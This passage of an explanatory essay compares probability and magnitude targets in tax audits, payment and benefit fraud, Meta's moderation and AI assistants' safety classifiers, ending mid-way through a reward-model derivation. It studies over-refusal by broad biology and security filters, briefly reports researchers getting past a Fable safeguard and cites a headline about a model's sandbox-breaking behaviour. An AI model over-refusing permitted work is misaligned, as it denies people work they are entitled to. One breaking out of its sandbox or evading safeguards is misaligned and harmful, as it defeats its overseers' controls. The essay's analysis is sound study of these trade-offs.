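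Kuppler and colleagues argue instead that everyone should have the same chance of a prediction error of any kind, because nobody deserves or needs a higher one. If each unchecked return in the example with 200 checks counts as a prediction that the return is correct, ranking by *p* gives the wrong answer for 38% of group A and 10% of group B, while ranking by *r* gives 30% and 26%. The magnitude target brings the two groups' error rates much closer together, but all the wrong answers in group A are then undetected tax errors, which do no harm to the people who made them, while most of those in group B are wrong audits.

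### Treating different people differently

The rules about equal error rates are versions of *horizontal equity*, which means treating similar people alike. *Vertical equity* means treating people differently in ways that suit their different positions. Black and colleagues apply vertical equity to income, partly because a dollar matters less to someone who has more money. One possible test they give is whether the chance of an audit increases with income, or at least never falls.

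Predicting amounts served vertical equity well in the tax simulations but badly in the hospital, if vertical equity there means that sicker people should get more help. A magnitude target serves vertical equity when the amount rises with the difference that matters, and people have to decide what that difference is.

Black and colleagues also judge each audit list by how closely its audit rates across incomes match those of the imaginary auditor who knows the amounts perfectly. That auditor ranks people by dollars, so the comparison favours models that predict dollars. An auditor who also considered how much each audit would hurt might choose a different list. Black and colleagues acknowledge that suitable treatment depends on value judgements, and leave a full analysis of the best tax policy to others.

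Because the income test uses audit rates, not false positive rates, a list could pass it even if every high earner on it had filed a correct return. An innocent high earner might reasonably ask why they should face a greater risk of audit than an innocent person with a lower income. The office could answer that high earners can bear an audit more easily, or that finding an error on a return like theirs would be worth more to the public.

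The second answer relies on a benefit to other people. Long leaves open whether such benefits can justify a lower threshold for one group, and asks whether judges could detain irritating people more readily because fewer people would miss them. If only the effects on the person flagged may count, the office can't justify auditing someone on weaker evidence by pointing to how much they might owe.

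## Payment and benefit fraud

A bank that questions a $5,000 card payment on weaker evidence than a $50 one holds up a customer who is probably honest, because a fraud of that size would be expensive. The tax office found the same approach hard to justify. Banks have long used rules of this kind. Wedge, Kanter and colleagues (2018) note in *Solving the false positives problem in fraud prediction using automated feature engineering* that early fraud systems used simple checks, such as whether a payment was above a certain amount.

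### How a bank scores a card payment

When someone pays by card, the shop's terminal sends the details to the bank that issued the card, and the bank has to approve or decline the payment almost at once. Wedge and colleagues describe the usual process, in which a model gives the payment a risk score, rules written by fraud experts narrow down the suspicious cases, and analysts in a round-the-clock monitoring centre examine the resulting alerts.

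Their own model used about 900 million card transactions from the Spanish bank BBVA. Customers had reported roughly one in 7,400 of them as fraudulent. The model's features included details of the payment, such as the amount and whether the customer was present, and of the card's history, such as its average payment and the usual time between payments. The model was a random forest trained to predict whether each transaction was fraudulent.

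On 1.852 million new transactions, the model produced 155,870 fewer false positives than the bank's existing system, a cut of 54%, which implies a fall from about 289,000 to 133,000. The test data seem to over-represent cards that thieves had used, so these counts are a poor guide to ordinary business. But the improvement came from better features, so a bank can avoid wrongly flagging many honest customers without changing its target.

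Training a model this way gives a $5 fraud and a $5,000 fraud the same weight. The usual loss for a fraudulent payment with score *s* is −ln *s*, so if the model gives both frauds a score of 10%, each adds about 2.3 to the total loss.

A model that predicts the probability of fraud can still use the amount as evidence. Wu (2026), in *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection*, removed every amount-based feature from a model of synthetic card payments. Average precision, which measures how well a model ranks frauds above honest payments on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.93 to 0.34. Ranking by the amount alone gave only 0.14, so the model was comparing each payment with the cardholder's habits rather than simply picking large payments. Honest customers who buy something unusual are therefore more exposed to false positives, even under a probability target.

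### Putting the cost in the training or in the decision

The simplest kind of cost-sensitive learning uses one price for every missed fraud and another for every false alarm. Elkan worked out how to build those prices into the training data. Suppose an algorithm normally flags a case when its probability is above 50%, and the bank wants a threshold of *p*\* instead. The analyst should multiply the number of honest examples by

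$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}.$$

Rebalancing the training data for a threshold of 1% means keeping one honest payment in 99, but this gives every payment the same threshold, whatever its size. Elkan also argued that rebalancing has little effect on some standard methods. He recommended leaving the data unchanged, estimating probabilities, and considering costs when making the decision.

Höppner and colleagues instead put each payment's amount into the training. Their models minimise the average expected cost,

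$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left[\,y_i(1-s_i)A_i + s_i c\,\right],$$

where *y* is 1 for a fraud and 0 for an honest payment, *s* is the score, *A* is the amount and *c* is the cost of contacting the cardholder. With *c* = €10, a fraud that scores 10% adds €5.50 to the sum if it is for €5, and €4,501 if it is for €5,000.

They tested this on 284,807 card payments from a public 2013 dataset, including 492 frauds, and on 31,763 payments from a large bank, including 506 frauds. On the public data, training on cost saved about €2,006 per test with logistic regression and €169 with boosted trees, compared with the ordinary versions. On the bank's data, it saved €0.62 per payment with logistic regression and €3.25 with boosted trees.

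The cost-trained logistic regression had the highest savings on the bank's data but the worst F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of frauds caught. On the public data, the two cost-trained models improved both savings and F1, so saving money doesn't always mean making more mistakes.

Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues (2022), in *Predict-then-optimize or predict-and-optimize*, compared the two approaches on nine datasets, two of them about payment fraud. Savings here are the share of costs avoided, compared with the cheaper of flagging everyone and flagging no one. These are the averages for the neural networks:

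| How the network was trained | Savings with a 50% threshold | Savings with a threshold for each case |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 12% | 41% |
| Cases weighted by their cost | 40% | 13% |
| Expected cost | 34% | 36% |

The ordinary model did best, provided the threshold accounted for each case's costs. The weighted model did badly because combining it with the same thresholds counted the costs twice. Its scores were no longer probabilities, and once the researchers converted them back, savings rose to 36%.

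These thresholds saved more money but made the classifications less accurate. When the researchers chose the ordinary network's threshold to maximise F1 instead, F1 rose from 0.36 to 0.47 and savings fell from 41% to 29%. *Instance-dependent cost-sensitive learning*, a second paper on the same datasets, by Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues, compared training on each case's own costs with training on average costs. For boosted trees that minimised expected cost, using individual costs raised savings from 34% to 38% but lowered F1 from 0.44 to 0.38.

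### Large purchases and small frauds

Wu's recent study used a test set of 118,108 real online payments from the payments company Vesta, of which 4,064 were fraudulent. The bank could check 1% of all the payments, or about 1,180.

| Order of checking | Fraud money caught | Share of flagged money that was fraudulent | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud score | 18.8% | 89% | 0.55 |
| Score from a model with frauds weighted by amount | 24.2% | 68% | 0.44 |
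| Fraud score × amount | 38.4% | 33% | 0.31 |

Multiplying the score by the payment amount doubled the fraud money caught, but the table implies that the value of honest payments held up rose more than thirtyfold. The bank would hold up almost four dollars of honest payments for each extra dollar of fraud it caught, compared with about 12 cents for every dollar caught under the original ranking.

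In the synthetic data, ranking by score alone already caught 99% of the fraud money, so multiplying the score by the amount could add very little, but it changed who was affected. The average honest payment flagged was $368 under the original ranking, and Wu's figures imply that it rose to at least about $600 when the amount was included. Customers making large purchases had more payments stopped, while some victims of small frauds dropped off the list.

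A bank could choose an order in between. On the Vesta data, when the score was multiplied by the square root of the amount, the ranking caught 33.5% of the fraud money. This kept about three-quarters of the full gain, with an average precision of 0.46. Wu's scores are not calibrated probabilities, so none of these orders is necessarily the cheapest for a bank.

Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, describe a system in use at Amazon that limits the burden on large orders. They reject ranking by price times probability because almost every expensive order would then go to an investigator, delaying honest customers. Their rule also counts the profit margin *m*, the share of the price lost to a fraud *d*, the cost of an investigation *c* and a "friction" cost *f* for annoying an honest customer. An order with price *v* should pass if its probability of fraud is below

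$$\frac{vm+c+f}{v(m+d)+f}.$$

With a 10% margin, a 90% loss, a $5 investigation and $20 of friction, the threshold is about 43% for a $50 order, 14% for a $500 order and 10.5% for a $5,000 order. It never falls below 10%, however large the order. If the seller compared only the $5 investigation with the price, it would investigate the $5,000 order at a fraud probability of 0.1%.

The lower limit comes from the margin, because the formula treats every investigated order as a lost sale. The friction cost is the same for a pair of shoes and a wedding dress, so the rule probably still undercounts the harm of delaying some large purchases.

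### How often banks decline honest payments

Official statistics measure successful fraud in detail. OSMP (2026), the French observatory for payment security, counted 7.2 million fraudulent transactions in 2025, worth €1.2 billion across cards, cheques, transfers and other payments. Card fraud came to €47 for every €100,000 spent. These figures exclude honest payments that banks refused.

The better-known estimates of wrongful declines come from Javelin, a consultancy. *Overcoming False Positives* (Marchini and Van Dyke, 2015) estimated that 15% of legitimate cardholders had at least one payment declined for suspected fraud in a year. *Addressing the Threat of False Positive Declines* estimated that 6.7% of consumers were affected in 2017. The two figures may cover different populations, so the difference between them may not reflect a fall in wrongful declines.

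They are also not false positive rates for payments. If someone makes 500 honest payments a year and each has an independent one in 3,000 chance of being declined, that person has a 15% chance of at least one decline that year.

*Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) reports catching 28.57% of frauds at a false positive rate of 0.170%. At that rate, the same customer would have a 57% chance of at least one false alarm a year. The paper gives false positives a weight of 13 in its cost function because a wrongly declined customer may take years of business elsewhere. If a missed fraud has a weight of 1, the bank should decline a payment only when it is at least 93% sure of fraud. Höppner and colleagues would contact the cardholder about a €1,000 payment once the probability of fraud is just over 1%. Most of the gap between the two thresholds arises because Höppner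 and colleagues assume a false positive leads to a short call, while the 2026 paper assumes it may lose the bank a customer.

### How fraudsters adapt

Fraudsters can respond to an amount-based rule by taking less. Butler and colleagues expect fraudulent orders to cluster just under the threshold, because fraudsters probe a system until they find what it lets through. In training, they therefore give orders near the threshold extra weight that falls exponentially with distance. If fraudsters gather there, the model will become more likely to treat similar honest orders as fraudulent.

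A fixed limit is easier to avoid. OSMP's *Presentation du rapport annuel 2025* (2026) lists a lower limit of €500 per merchant per day, apparently for card payments made by post or phone. A thief can spend €499 at each of several merchants, while an honest customer booking a €700 hotel room by phone has to pay another way.

Thieves also test stolen card numbers with tiny payments before spending larger sums. Ionescu, writing in the trade publication The Paypers, lists card testing among the five main fraud threats to merchants in 2025. Card testing may explain why a third of the frauds in the public data that Höppner and colleagues used were for less than €1.10. With a €10 cost for each check, their rule would never flag one of these payments, even if the model gave a 100% probability of fraud.

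A test payment can lead to a larger theft, so it is a mistake to count only the test payment as the possible loss. Suppose one test in ten leads to a €600 theft that the bank could have prevented. Stopping a €1 test then saves €61 on average, so the bank should check a €1 payment when the probability of fraud is above about 16%. Elkan's example allowed for this by assigning a $20 benefit to refusing a fraudulent payment, partly because refusing it might prevent further fraud.

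Some payments are too small for individual human review. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) studied payments made by AI agents, with a median of $0.007. At an assumed $1 per human review, a fraud detector cost $138 to run on $18 of payments, including $123 for reviews. The paper concludes that people should instead review an agent once enough evidence about it has built up. A false positive would then affect all of an agent's payments, not just one. Individual reviews would be affordable if the median payment were above about $0.50.

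### Who pays for the fraud

A company's models usually count the losses it has to cover. In Elkan's card example, the bank covers the whole loss from fraud and earns 2% on an honest payment, so it should refuse a $1,000 payment once the chance of fraud reaches about 4%. Under the formula from Butler and colleagues, a shop with a 10% margin that bears the loss itself should accept the same payment at a 5% chance of fraud. The same customer with the same evidence therefore gets a different answer depending on who would pay for the fraud.

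UK customers tricked into sending money by bank transfer used to depend largely on voluntary schemes for refunds. In October 2024, the Payment Systems Regulator began requiring banks to reimburse most of these victims, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half, and can usually deduct up to £100 from the refund.

Checking a £2,000 transfer might cost the sending bank £10. If the customer bears the whole loss from fraud, the bank gains nothing by checking except the customer's goodwill. If the bank bears half, as under the new rule, checking is worthwhile once the probability of fraud is above 1%, ignoring the £100 deduction. If the bank counted the whole £2,000, the threshold would be 0.5%. The new rule therefore gives banks a reason to question many more honest transfers, although it still doesn't make them count the full loss.

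The limit on reimbursement also caps how much each bank can lose. On a £200,000 transfer, the sending bank can lose at most £42,500, while the customer could lose £115,000. For a fraud under £100, both banks may owe nothing. The receiving bank can now lose money too, so it has more reason to freeze incoming payments, including those to honest recipients.

Liability could also change the labels, because people who expect a refund have more reason to report fraud. A model can learn only from the fraud people report.

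The harm of a wrongful refusal doesn't appear in a company's accounts in the same way. Elkan argues that any sensible cost table for loans must give the same value to refusing a good applicant as to refusing a bad one, because the lender has the same cash after either refusal. That is correct for the lender, but it leaves out the harm to the good applicant, who goes without the loan.

### What benefit-fraud models predict

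California's model for finding stolen welfare payments, described earlier, predicts the probability of theft. The state team's five-to-one penalty for missed thefts doesn't increase with the amount stolen.

The penalty also changes what the score means. If it works like giving each theft five times the weight of a legitimate withdrawal, a score of 35%, the state's cutoff, corresponds to a true probability of only about 10%. About nine in ten withdrawals at the cutoff would then be legitimate. The people wrongly flagged are the welfare recipients the system is meant to protect.

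Amsterdam's Smart Check scored new welfare applications rather than payments. The city trained it on past investigations to estimate how likely an application was to need investigating, so the score was a probability, not an expected sum of money. Lighthouse Reports, working with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, reported that the first version wrongly flagged migrants and men more often than other applicants. The city reweighted the training data to correct this. In a live trial in 2023, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, so the errors had shifted to different applicants even though the model still predicted likelihood rather than amount. Amsterdam then abandoned it.

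Predicting the amount of a benefit overpayment, instead of its probability, would probably shift errors toward larger or poorer households. Unpaid tax tends to rise with income, but the most that an agency can overpay someone depends on how much benefit that person receives, and these households often receive more. Suppose that a single claimant has an 8% chance of a €1,500 overpayment and a family with three children has a 5% chance of a €4,000 one. A system that predicts probability would investigate the single claimant first, while one that predicts amounts would start with the family, whose expected overpayment is €200 compared with €120, even though the family is less likely to have been overpaid.

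## Content moderation and the safety filters of AI assistants

A platform that wants to rank suspected rule violations by seriousness must first decide how much worse a threat is than an insult, because it can't measure them in money as an investigator can measure a suspected overpayment. Companies that run AI assistants have the same problem with far higher stakes, because one answer among many millions might help someone build a weapon.

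### From the classifier to the queue

When someone posts on Facebook, a classifier estimates the chance that the post breaks a rule. According to Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020), the company may remove the post automatically if that estimate is close to certainty. Less certain cases go to human reviewers, ranked by how likely the post is to break a rule, how severe the harm is and how widely the post is spreading. Facebook's parent company, renamed Meta in 2021, lists the same three factors.

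Three invented posts show how the order changes with each factor. Severity is in points of harm per view. The simplest way to combine the factors is to multiply them.

| Post | Chance of a violation | Severity | Expected views | Chance × severity | Chance × severity × views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult to men in general | 90% | 1 | 2,000 | 0.9 | 1,800 |
| Threat against a neighbour | 40% | 20 | 500 | 8 | 4,000 |
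| Rumour that a minority is spreading disease | 25% | 10 | 50,000 | 2.5 | 125,000 |

Ranking the posts only by their chance of a violation puts the insult first. Including severity puts the threat first, and including views as well puts the rumour first. The reviewer then starts with the rumour, which has a 75% chance of being allowed.

A review matters much less to a post's author than an audit does to a taxpayer, because the author may never know about it if the post stays up in the meantime. The platform burdens authors when it removes posts automatically or hides them until someone has time to check.

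Multiplying by views is also flawed, because the neighbour is in the same danger whether 500 people see the threat or five. Meta's definition of severity is odd, since it is based on how likely the content is to lead to harm, which is another probability. By that definition, a 10% chance of a bruise is as severe as a 10% chance of a death.

Reach should affect removal differently from the way it affects the queue. Let *s* be the harm per view if a post breaks the rules, *k* the loss per view if the platform removes a legitimate post, and *V* the number of views still to come. A wrongful removal then costs *kV* and a missed violation costs *sV*, so under the earlier threshold rule the platform should remove the post when

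$$p > \frac{kV}{kV+sV} = \frac{k}{k+s}.$$

The number of views, *V*, cancels out, so a post's popularity is no reason to remove it on weaker evidence. Popular posts should still be checked earlier, because either mistake affects more people. If a platform counts only the author's annoyance as the damage from a wrongful removal, *V* affects only the estimated harm of leaving a post up, and the platform will remove popular posts on weaker evidence.

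### Extra review for prominent accounts

Meta treats a flagged person's reach as a reason to be more careful about removing their posts. Its cross-check programme gives posts by some politicians, celebrities and business partners additional human review before removal.

The expected loss from a wrongful removal is (1 − *p*)*kV*. Suppose the classifier flags a celebrity's post that 10 million people would see and gives it a 90% chance of being a violation. It also flags an ordinary user's post that 200 people would see and gives it a 10% chance. Removing the celebrity's post would wrongly block a million views on average, compared with 180 for the ordinary user's post. A reviewer who ranks posts by expected loss would check the celebrity's first, even though the system is very probably right about that post and wrong about the ordinary user's.

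The same reach multiplies the harm if the celebrity's post does break the rules. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation, examined cross-check in a 2022 opinion. It found that decisions took more than five days on average and that posts stayed up in the meantime, by which point most of their eventual viewers would have seen them. Since views cancel out of the removal threshold, prominence can justify a faster check but not a longer wait. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) says that the opinion has led the company to make better use of another review system to reduce wrongful removals.

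### Facebook's "worst of the worst" project

For years, Facebook's automated systems gave an insult to White people the same weight as an antisemitic slur. *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments* (Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly, 2020) uses internal documents to describe a project to change this. A later Washington Post article, reprinted by the Press Herald, describes the research behind the project and what executives did with the proposal.

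In 2019 Facebook's researchers asked more than 10,000 users to rate 75 examples of hate speech. Of the ten rated worst, five attacked Black people, two attacked LGBTQ people, and three were violent comments about women, Mexicans and White people. White conservatives whom the team visited in the American South broadly agreed with these ratings. The researchers also found that 55% of the content that users reported as most harmful was aimed at Black people, Muslims, Jews or LGBTQ people.

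According to a document from April 2020, roughly 90% of hate speech removals involved contempt for White people and men, though the period it covers is unclear. Mild insults such as "men are pigs" are common, and Facebook's classifier had become good at detecting them. Facebook had also barred it from automatically deleting many slurs, because communities sometimes use those words about themselves in a friendly way.

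Facebook said in 2019 that its systems caught more than 80% of hate speech before anyone reported it. That figure counted mild and severe posts equally. If 90 of every 100 hateful posts were mild, a system could have reached it by finding 85 of those and none of the severe ones.

In December 2019 the researchers proposed limiting automatic removal to hate speech against Black people, Jews, Muslims, LGBTQ people or people of mixed race, and direct threats against anyone. Users would still be able to report everything else. Executives rejected this in February 2020. They accepted a narrower change, which engineers announced internally that October. Facebook scored types of attack by perceived harm and classed contempt for "Whites", "men" and "Americans" as "low-sensitivity". Such comments still broke the rules, but the software no longer deleted them automatically. Dwoskin and colleagues report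 that this reduced deletions by roughly 10,000 a day.

The people who had written these comments gained most directly. They included Black users describing discrimination, who had learned to write "wipipo" to stop the software from reacting to the word "white". Members of one private group for Black women, some of whom were dealing with domestic violence, avoided the phrase "men are trash".

The number of false positives among the 10,000 deletions is unknown. "Men are trash" broke the rules, so flagging it was correct, however little harm it did. A post that merely mentioned White people in an account of racism was a false positive. Facebook did not publish the accuracy of its hate speech software or record whether the software removed some groups' posts more often.

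The change did less for the targets of severe abuse. Unlike tax audits, automatic deletions aren't limited to a fixed number, so sparing 10,000 mild posts doesn't help the software find additional severe ones. Facebook would have had to improve its detection of severe posts separately. Some Black users also told Dwoskin and colleagues that wrongful removals were still increasing.

### Meta's change of January 2025

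Five years later Meta made much wider use of severity in its moderation. It kept searching automatically for illegal content and the most serious violations, but would rely more on users' reports for lesser ones. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company also turned off systems that made too many mistakes, raised the confidence its software needed to remove a post, and sometimes required several layers of review.

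In 2020 the company had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from low severity. VentureBeat's *Facebook's redoubled AI efforts won't stop the spread of harmful content* quotes a product manager, Ryan Barnes, who expected more automation "when violating content is less severe". Low severity was then a reason to let software decide and save reviewers for serious cases, whereas in 2025 it was a reason for the software to leave the post alone. The author of a mild joke is far more likely to lose the post under the 2020 policy.

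Meta estimated that 10% to 20% of its removals in December 2024 had been mistakes, leaving aside large spam attacks. Later reports give these figures:

| Period | Share of removals that were wrong | Violent and graphic content on Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 10–20% | 0.06–0.07% |
| Early 2025 | – | about 0.09% |
| July–September 2025 | under 10% on Facebook, under 13% on Instagram | 0.19–0.20% |
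| October–December 2025 | – | 0.15–0.16% |
| April–June 2026 | about 9% on Facebook, 8% on Instagram | 0.20–0.21% |

The share of wrong removals fell, while violent and graphic content roughly tripled. Meta attributed part of the rise in early 2025, and the rise that spring, to its efforts to reduce mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes the next increase largely to changes in how reviewers labelled the samples, and Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) attributes the latest one to real-world events. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) also announces that the company will start using AI to help measure harmful content, so the last row may not be comparable with the others. The policy probably caused some of the increase, but how much can't be determined from these figures.

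Most other categories changed little. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% in early 2025, which Meta attributed to a spike in March.

Meta says it had cut mistakes in the United States by half by the end of March 2025 and by more than 75% by the summer. SMEX, a digital rights organisation based in Beirut, objects that a company that looks for fewer violations will naturally make fewer mistakes. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* supports the objection, reporting that Facebook acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, the fewest since 2018. If the share of American removals that were wrong fell from 15% to 9%, a 75% cut in mistakes would also require nearly 60% fewer removals. But removing less doesn't by itself lower the share of removals that are wrong, so the improvement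 in that share is evidence of better decisions.

Meta also points out that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of everything people post. This is close to a false positive rate, and it sounds tiny for the same reason HMRC's 1% did. Users post hundreds of billions of items a quarter, and 0.1% of 200 billion is 200 million.

Meta also measures the two kinds of mistake in different units. It measures harmful content by views, so a violation seen by a million people counts far more than one seen by ten. Meta's *Precision* (2025) defines the share of correct removals by counting items, so wrongly removing a widely read news report counts the same as wrongly removing a comment to three friends. Meta therefore uses something like a magnitude target for the harmful content it misses and a yes-or-no measure for wrongful removals.

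### Who decides what is severe

Someone has to set the scale before a platform can rank posts by severity, and people disagree about that scale for political reasons. A document prepared for Joel Kaplan, then Facebook's head of global public policy, warned that some "conservative partners" might regard hatred of transgender people as an expression of opinion. Executives also feared that the 2019 proposal protected a few groups at the expense of others. Andy Stone, a company spokesman, defended the decision, saying the full plan would have reduced automatic removals of content such as claims that women are inferior.

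The 2025 changes drew the same kind of disagreement. FIRE, an American free speech organisation, welcomed the decision to limit automated flagging to the most severe violations, because such systems always produce false positives and need human review. Meta loosened some of its rules at the same time, and EFF, a digital rights group, objected that it did so selectively, particularly by allowing more speech against LGBTQ people.

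A survey of users, like the one in 2019, is a reasonable start, but it gives an average for a type of statement. That average misses context, such as whether "Men are trash" appears in a support group for abused women or in a campaign against one man.

People don't need to agree on exact weights, though. In the invented queue, ranking by both chance and severity puts the threat above the insult as long as the threat is more than 2.25 times as severe. Someone who scores the threat at 5 and someone who scores it at 50 would put the two posts in the same order. Disagreement matters most when posts rank close together or when people can't agree which is worse.

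### Imagining everyone who might ask

AI developers limit misuse in two main ways. They train the model to refuse some requests, often using reward models, and they run separate classifiers that check requests and answers and can stop the model from responding.

A classifier can't determine who wrote the question it is classifying. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, sets out how its Claude models should behave. It suggests that Claude handle this uncertainty by imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the best response for the whole group. Some help is so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one person in a million would misuse it. Other requests deserve an answer even if most of the people asking mean harm, because the potential harm is small or the answer is very useful to the rest.

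Let *q* be the share of senders who intend harm, *u* the chance that the answer makes the difference to one of them, *M* the damage that follows, and *b* the value of the answer to an honest person. Refusing is better on average when

$$q\,u\,M > (1-q)\,b.$$

Suppose that one in a million people who ask how to grow a certain virus wants to start an epidemic, that answering would raise that person's chance of success by one percentage point, and that the epidemic would cost $10 billion. The expected damage from answering is $100 per request. If an honest person values the answer at $20, refusing is better, although 999,999 of every million refusals are false positives.

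Suppose that 10% of the people who ask how a cheap bicycle lock fails are thieves, that the answer helps one thief in twenty, and that a stolen bicycle costs $500. The expected damage is $2.50 per request, compared with $18 of benefit. The assistant should answer, even though it would be answering 100,000 thieves in every million people.

A probability target would get both cases wrong, because it would block the lock question long before the virus question. The magnitude target gets them right only if the inputs are roughly right. If one in ten million people who ask the virus question is dangerous, instead of one in a million, the expected damage falls to $10 and refusal is no longer justified. The IRS can check its estimates with random audits, but an AI company has hardly any confirmed cases of catastrophic misuse to learn from, so it may be guessing when it decides to block a million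 honest people.

### Why biologists and security researchers bear the errors

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, alongside Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards for a small group of approved organisations. When Fable's classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. (A third classifier looked for attempts to copy the model's abilities.)

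Anthropic deliberately made the filters broad. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the company blocks to be surer of catching the dangerous ones. Fable's margin was much larger than that of any earlier Claude model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that Anthropic knowingly launched Fable with almost all biology questions blocked, rather than hold the model back from everyone for weeks or months.

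These errors fall on particular professions because legitimate research looks like dangerous research. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research on the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. People with bad intentions can also disguise their requests as ordinary research. In security, repairing a flaw and exploiting it both require finding it first. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, told CSO that Fable had sent routine work, such as responding to security incidents, to the weaker model.

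At launch, Anthropic said that the filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure counts sessions instead of requests and includes requests the company was right to block, so it is not a false positive rate. The rate for any one profession could also be very different from the average. If biologists and security specialists account for 3% of sessions, and the filters trigger in all of theirs and 1% of everyone else's, the average is about 4%.

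Narrower filters have interrupted far fewer people. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), from Anthropic, reported that a filter aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. A 2026 version refused 0.05% of traffic. Nearly all of this traffic is harmless, so these figures are close to false positive rates, though they too are averages over all users.

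Anthropic has since reduced the number of blocks several times. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* covers the second change in this table, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports the third:

| Change | Reported fall in blocks | What Fable still passes to a weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| New biology filter, August 2026 | about 85% | Virology, toxicology, molecular design |
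| New security filter, Fable 5.1 | about 60% per coding session | Penetration testing, writing exploits |
| Both filters, Fable 5.2, November 2026 | about 60% in security, 40% in biology | Penetration testing, writing exploits, most biology research |

If the measures are comparable, the filters now produce about 16% as many security blocks and 9% as many biology blocks as before these changes. Anthropic says the latest safeguards are as robust as the previous ones.

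The August change helped students, doctors and patients trying to understand lab results. Professional biologists and drug developers saw much less improvement, because the company still considers their work too easy to misuse. Part of the drop in security blocks came from a rule change rather than greater accuracy, because Fable 5.1 was allowed to help users find software flaws and Fable 5 was not.

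Anthropic's usual definition of a false positive leaves out many of these researchers. For Fable 5.1, it describes false positives as uses that "the classifier is not intended to block". The classifier is meant to block research that could have harmful uses, so blocking an honest virologist counts as correct. If the label were actual misuse, the same block would be a false positive. As with the tax office's $100 error, whether a case counts as an error depends on the label.

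### Less severe refusals and access by application

A developer can also reduce the harm of each false positive. A Fable user whose request triggers a filter receives a notice and an answer from a weaker model, which for most people is much better than no answer. But when a wrong flag does less harm, it becomes worthwhile to flag on weaker evidence, as it is for a bank that only phones the customer. A milder response can therefore lead to more false positives, and the total burden on users could rise or fall.

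OpenAI had trained its models to judge whether a request was harmful and then either comply fully or refuse. Its paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a method that scores the answer instead. Training rewards the model for being as helpful as it can within the safety rules and penalises it for breaking them, more heavily for more severe violations. The model can then answer an ambiguous question by explaining the general science and leaving out the operational details. OpenAI found that models trained this way were more helpful and that their violations were less severe. The general explanation may be enough for a student, but a specialist probably knows it already and wanted the details.

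Severity is as contested here as on social media. On 12 June 2026 the US government placed export controls on two new Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had got past one of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after government approval on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic's tests found that several weaker models could do the same things, and the company considered the failure minor, but it still added a classifier that flagged more harmless requests during routine programming. Anthropic says the industry has no agreed way to measure how severe such failures are, and has begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The episode also gave Anthropic a strong commercial reason to worry more about misses than false positives.

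Anthropic defends its broad filters on the grounds that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and that blocking those questions let everyone else use the model sooner. It also believes that AI can do the most good in biology and medicine, which makes the harm from a wrong block harder to dismiss. The earlier calculation valued an honest answer at $20. For a scientist developing a drug, it might be worth $2,000, far more than the $100 of expected damage. Because the filter has to use one value for everyone who sends the same words, it treats the people who lose most from a refusal the same as those who are merely curious.

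Requiring people to apply for access is one way to tell them apart. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos through two verification programmes. Vetting lowers *q*, because few people planning an attack can pass as an established laboratory, and it identifies people for whom *b* is high. It also bases the decision on who is asking rather than on the text of the request. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to selected US organisations, but Anthropic has since expanded both programmes.

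An independent researcher, or a student at a university with no partnership, may have the same honest purpose but no way to prove it. If Anthropic turns down their application, that is also a false positive, but it isn't counted in the figures for blocked requests. Those figures also leave out virologists who have stopped asking Fable about viruses. If enough of them give up, the number of blocks will fall even though the filter hasn't improved.

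## Reward models and the strength of preferences

Whether an AI assistant helps someone depends on its training as well as its filters. Training affects when the assistant refuses and how well it answers, and much of it relies on people who read two answers and choose the better one. Each choice records which answer the person preferred but not how much better they thought it was, so the target for a system trained on these choices is the probability that one answer is preferred to the other.

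### From votes to rewards

To train a *reward model*, a developer collects pairs of answers to the same prompts and asks human raters which answer in each pair is better. The reward model, usually an adapted language model, gives every answer a number called its reward. The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns the rewards of two answers into a predicted vote:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

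Two answers with equal rewards should each get half the votes. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 should get 73% of them, and one whose reward is higher by 3 should get 95%. Training adjusts the rewards until these predictions fit the raters' choices as well as possible. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer then trains the assistant to produce answers with a high expected reward, usually with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour.

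The reward model normally learns from the pooled votes of many raters, without knowing who cast which. Suppose that a share *q* of them prefer A, and let *d* be the gap between the two rewards. The average training loss for this pair is

$$-q\ln\sigma(d) - (1-q)\ln\sigma(-d).$$

Its slope is σ(*d*) − *q*, so the loss is lowest when σ(*d*) = *q*. Solving for *d* gives

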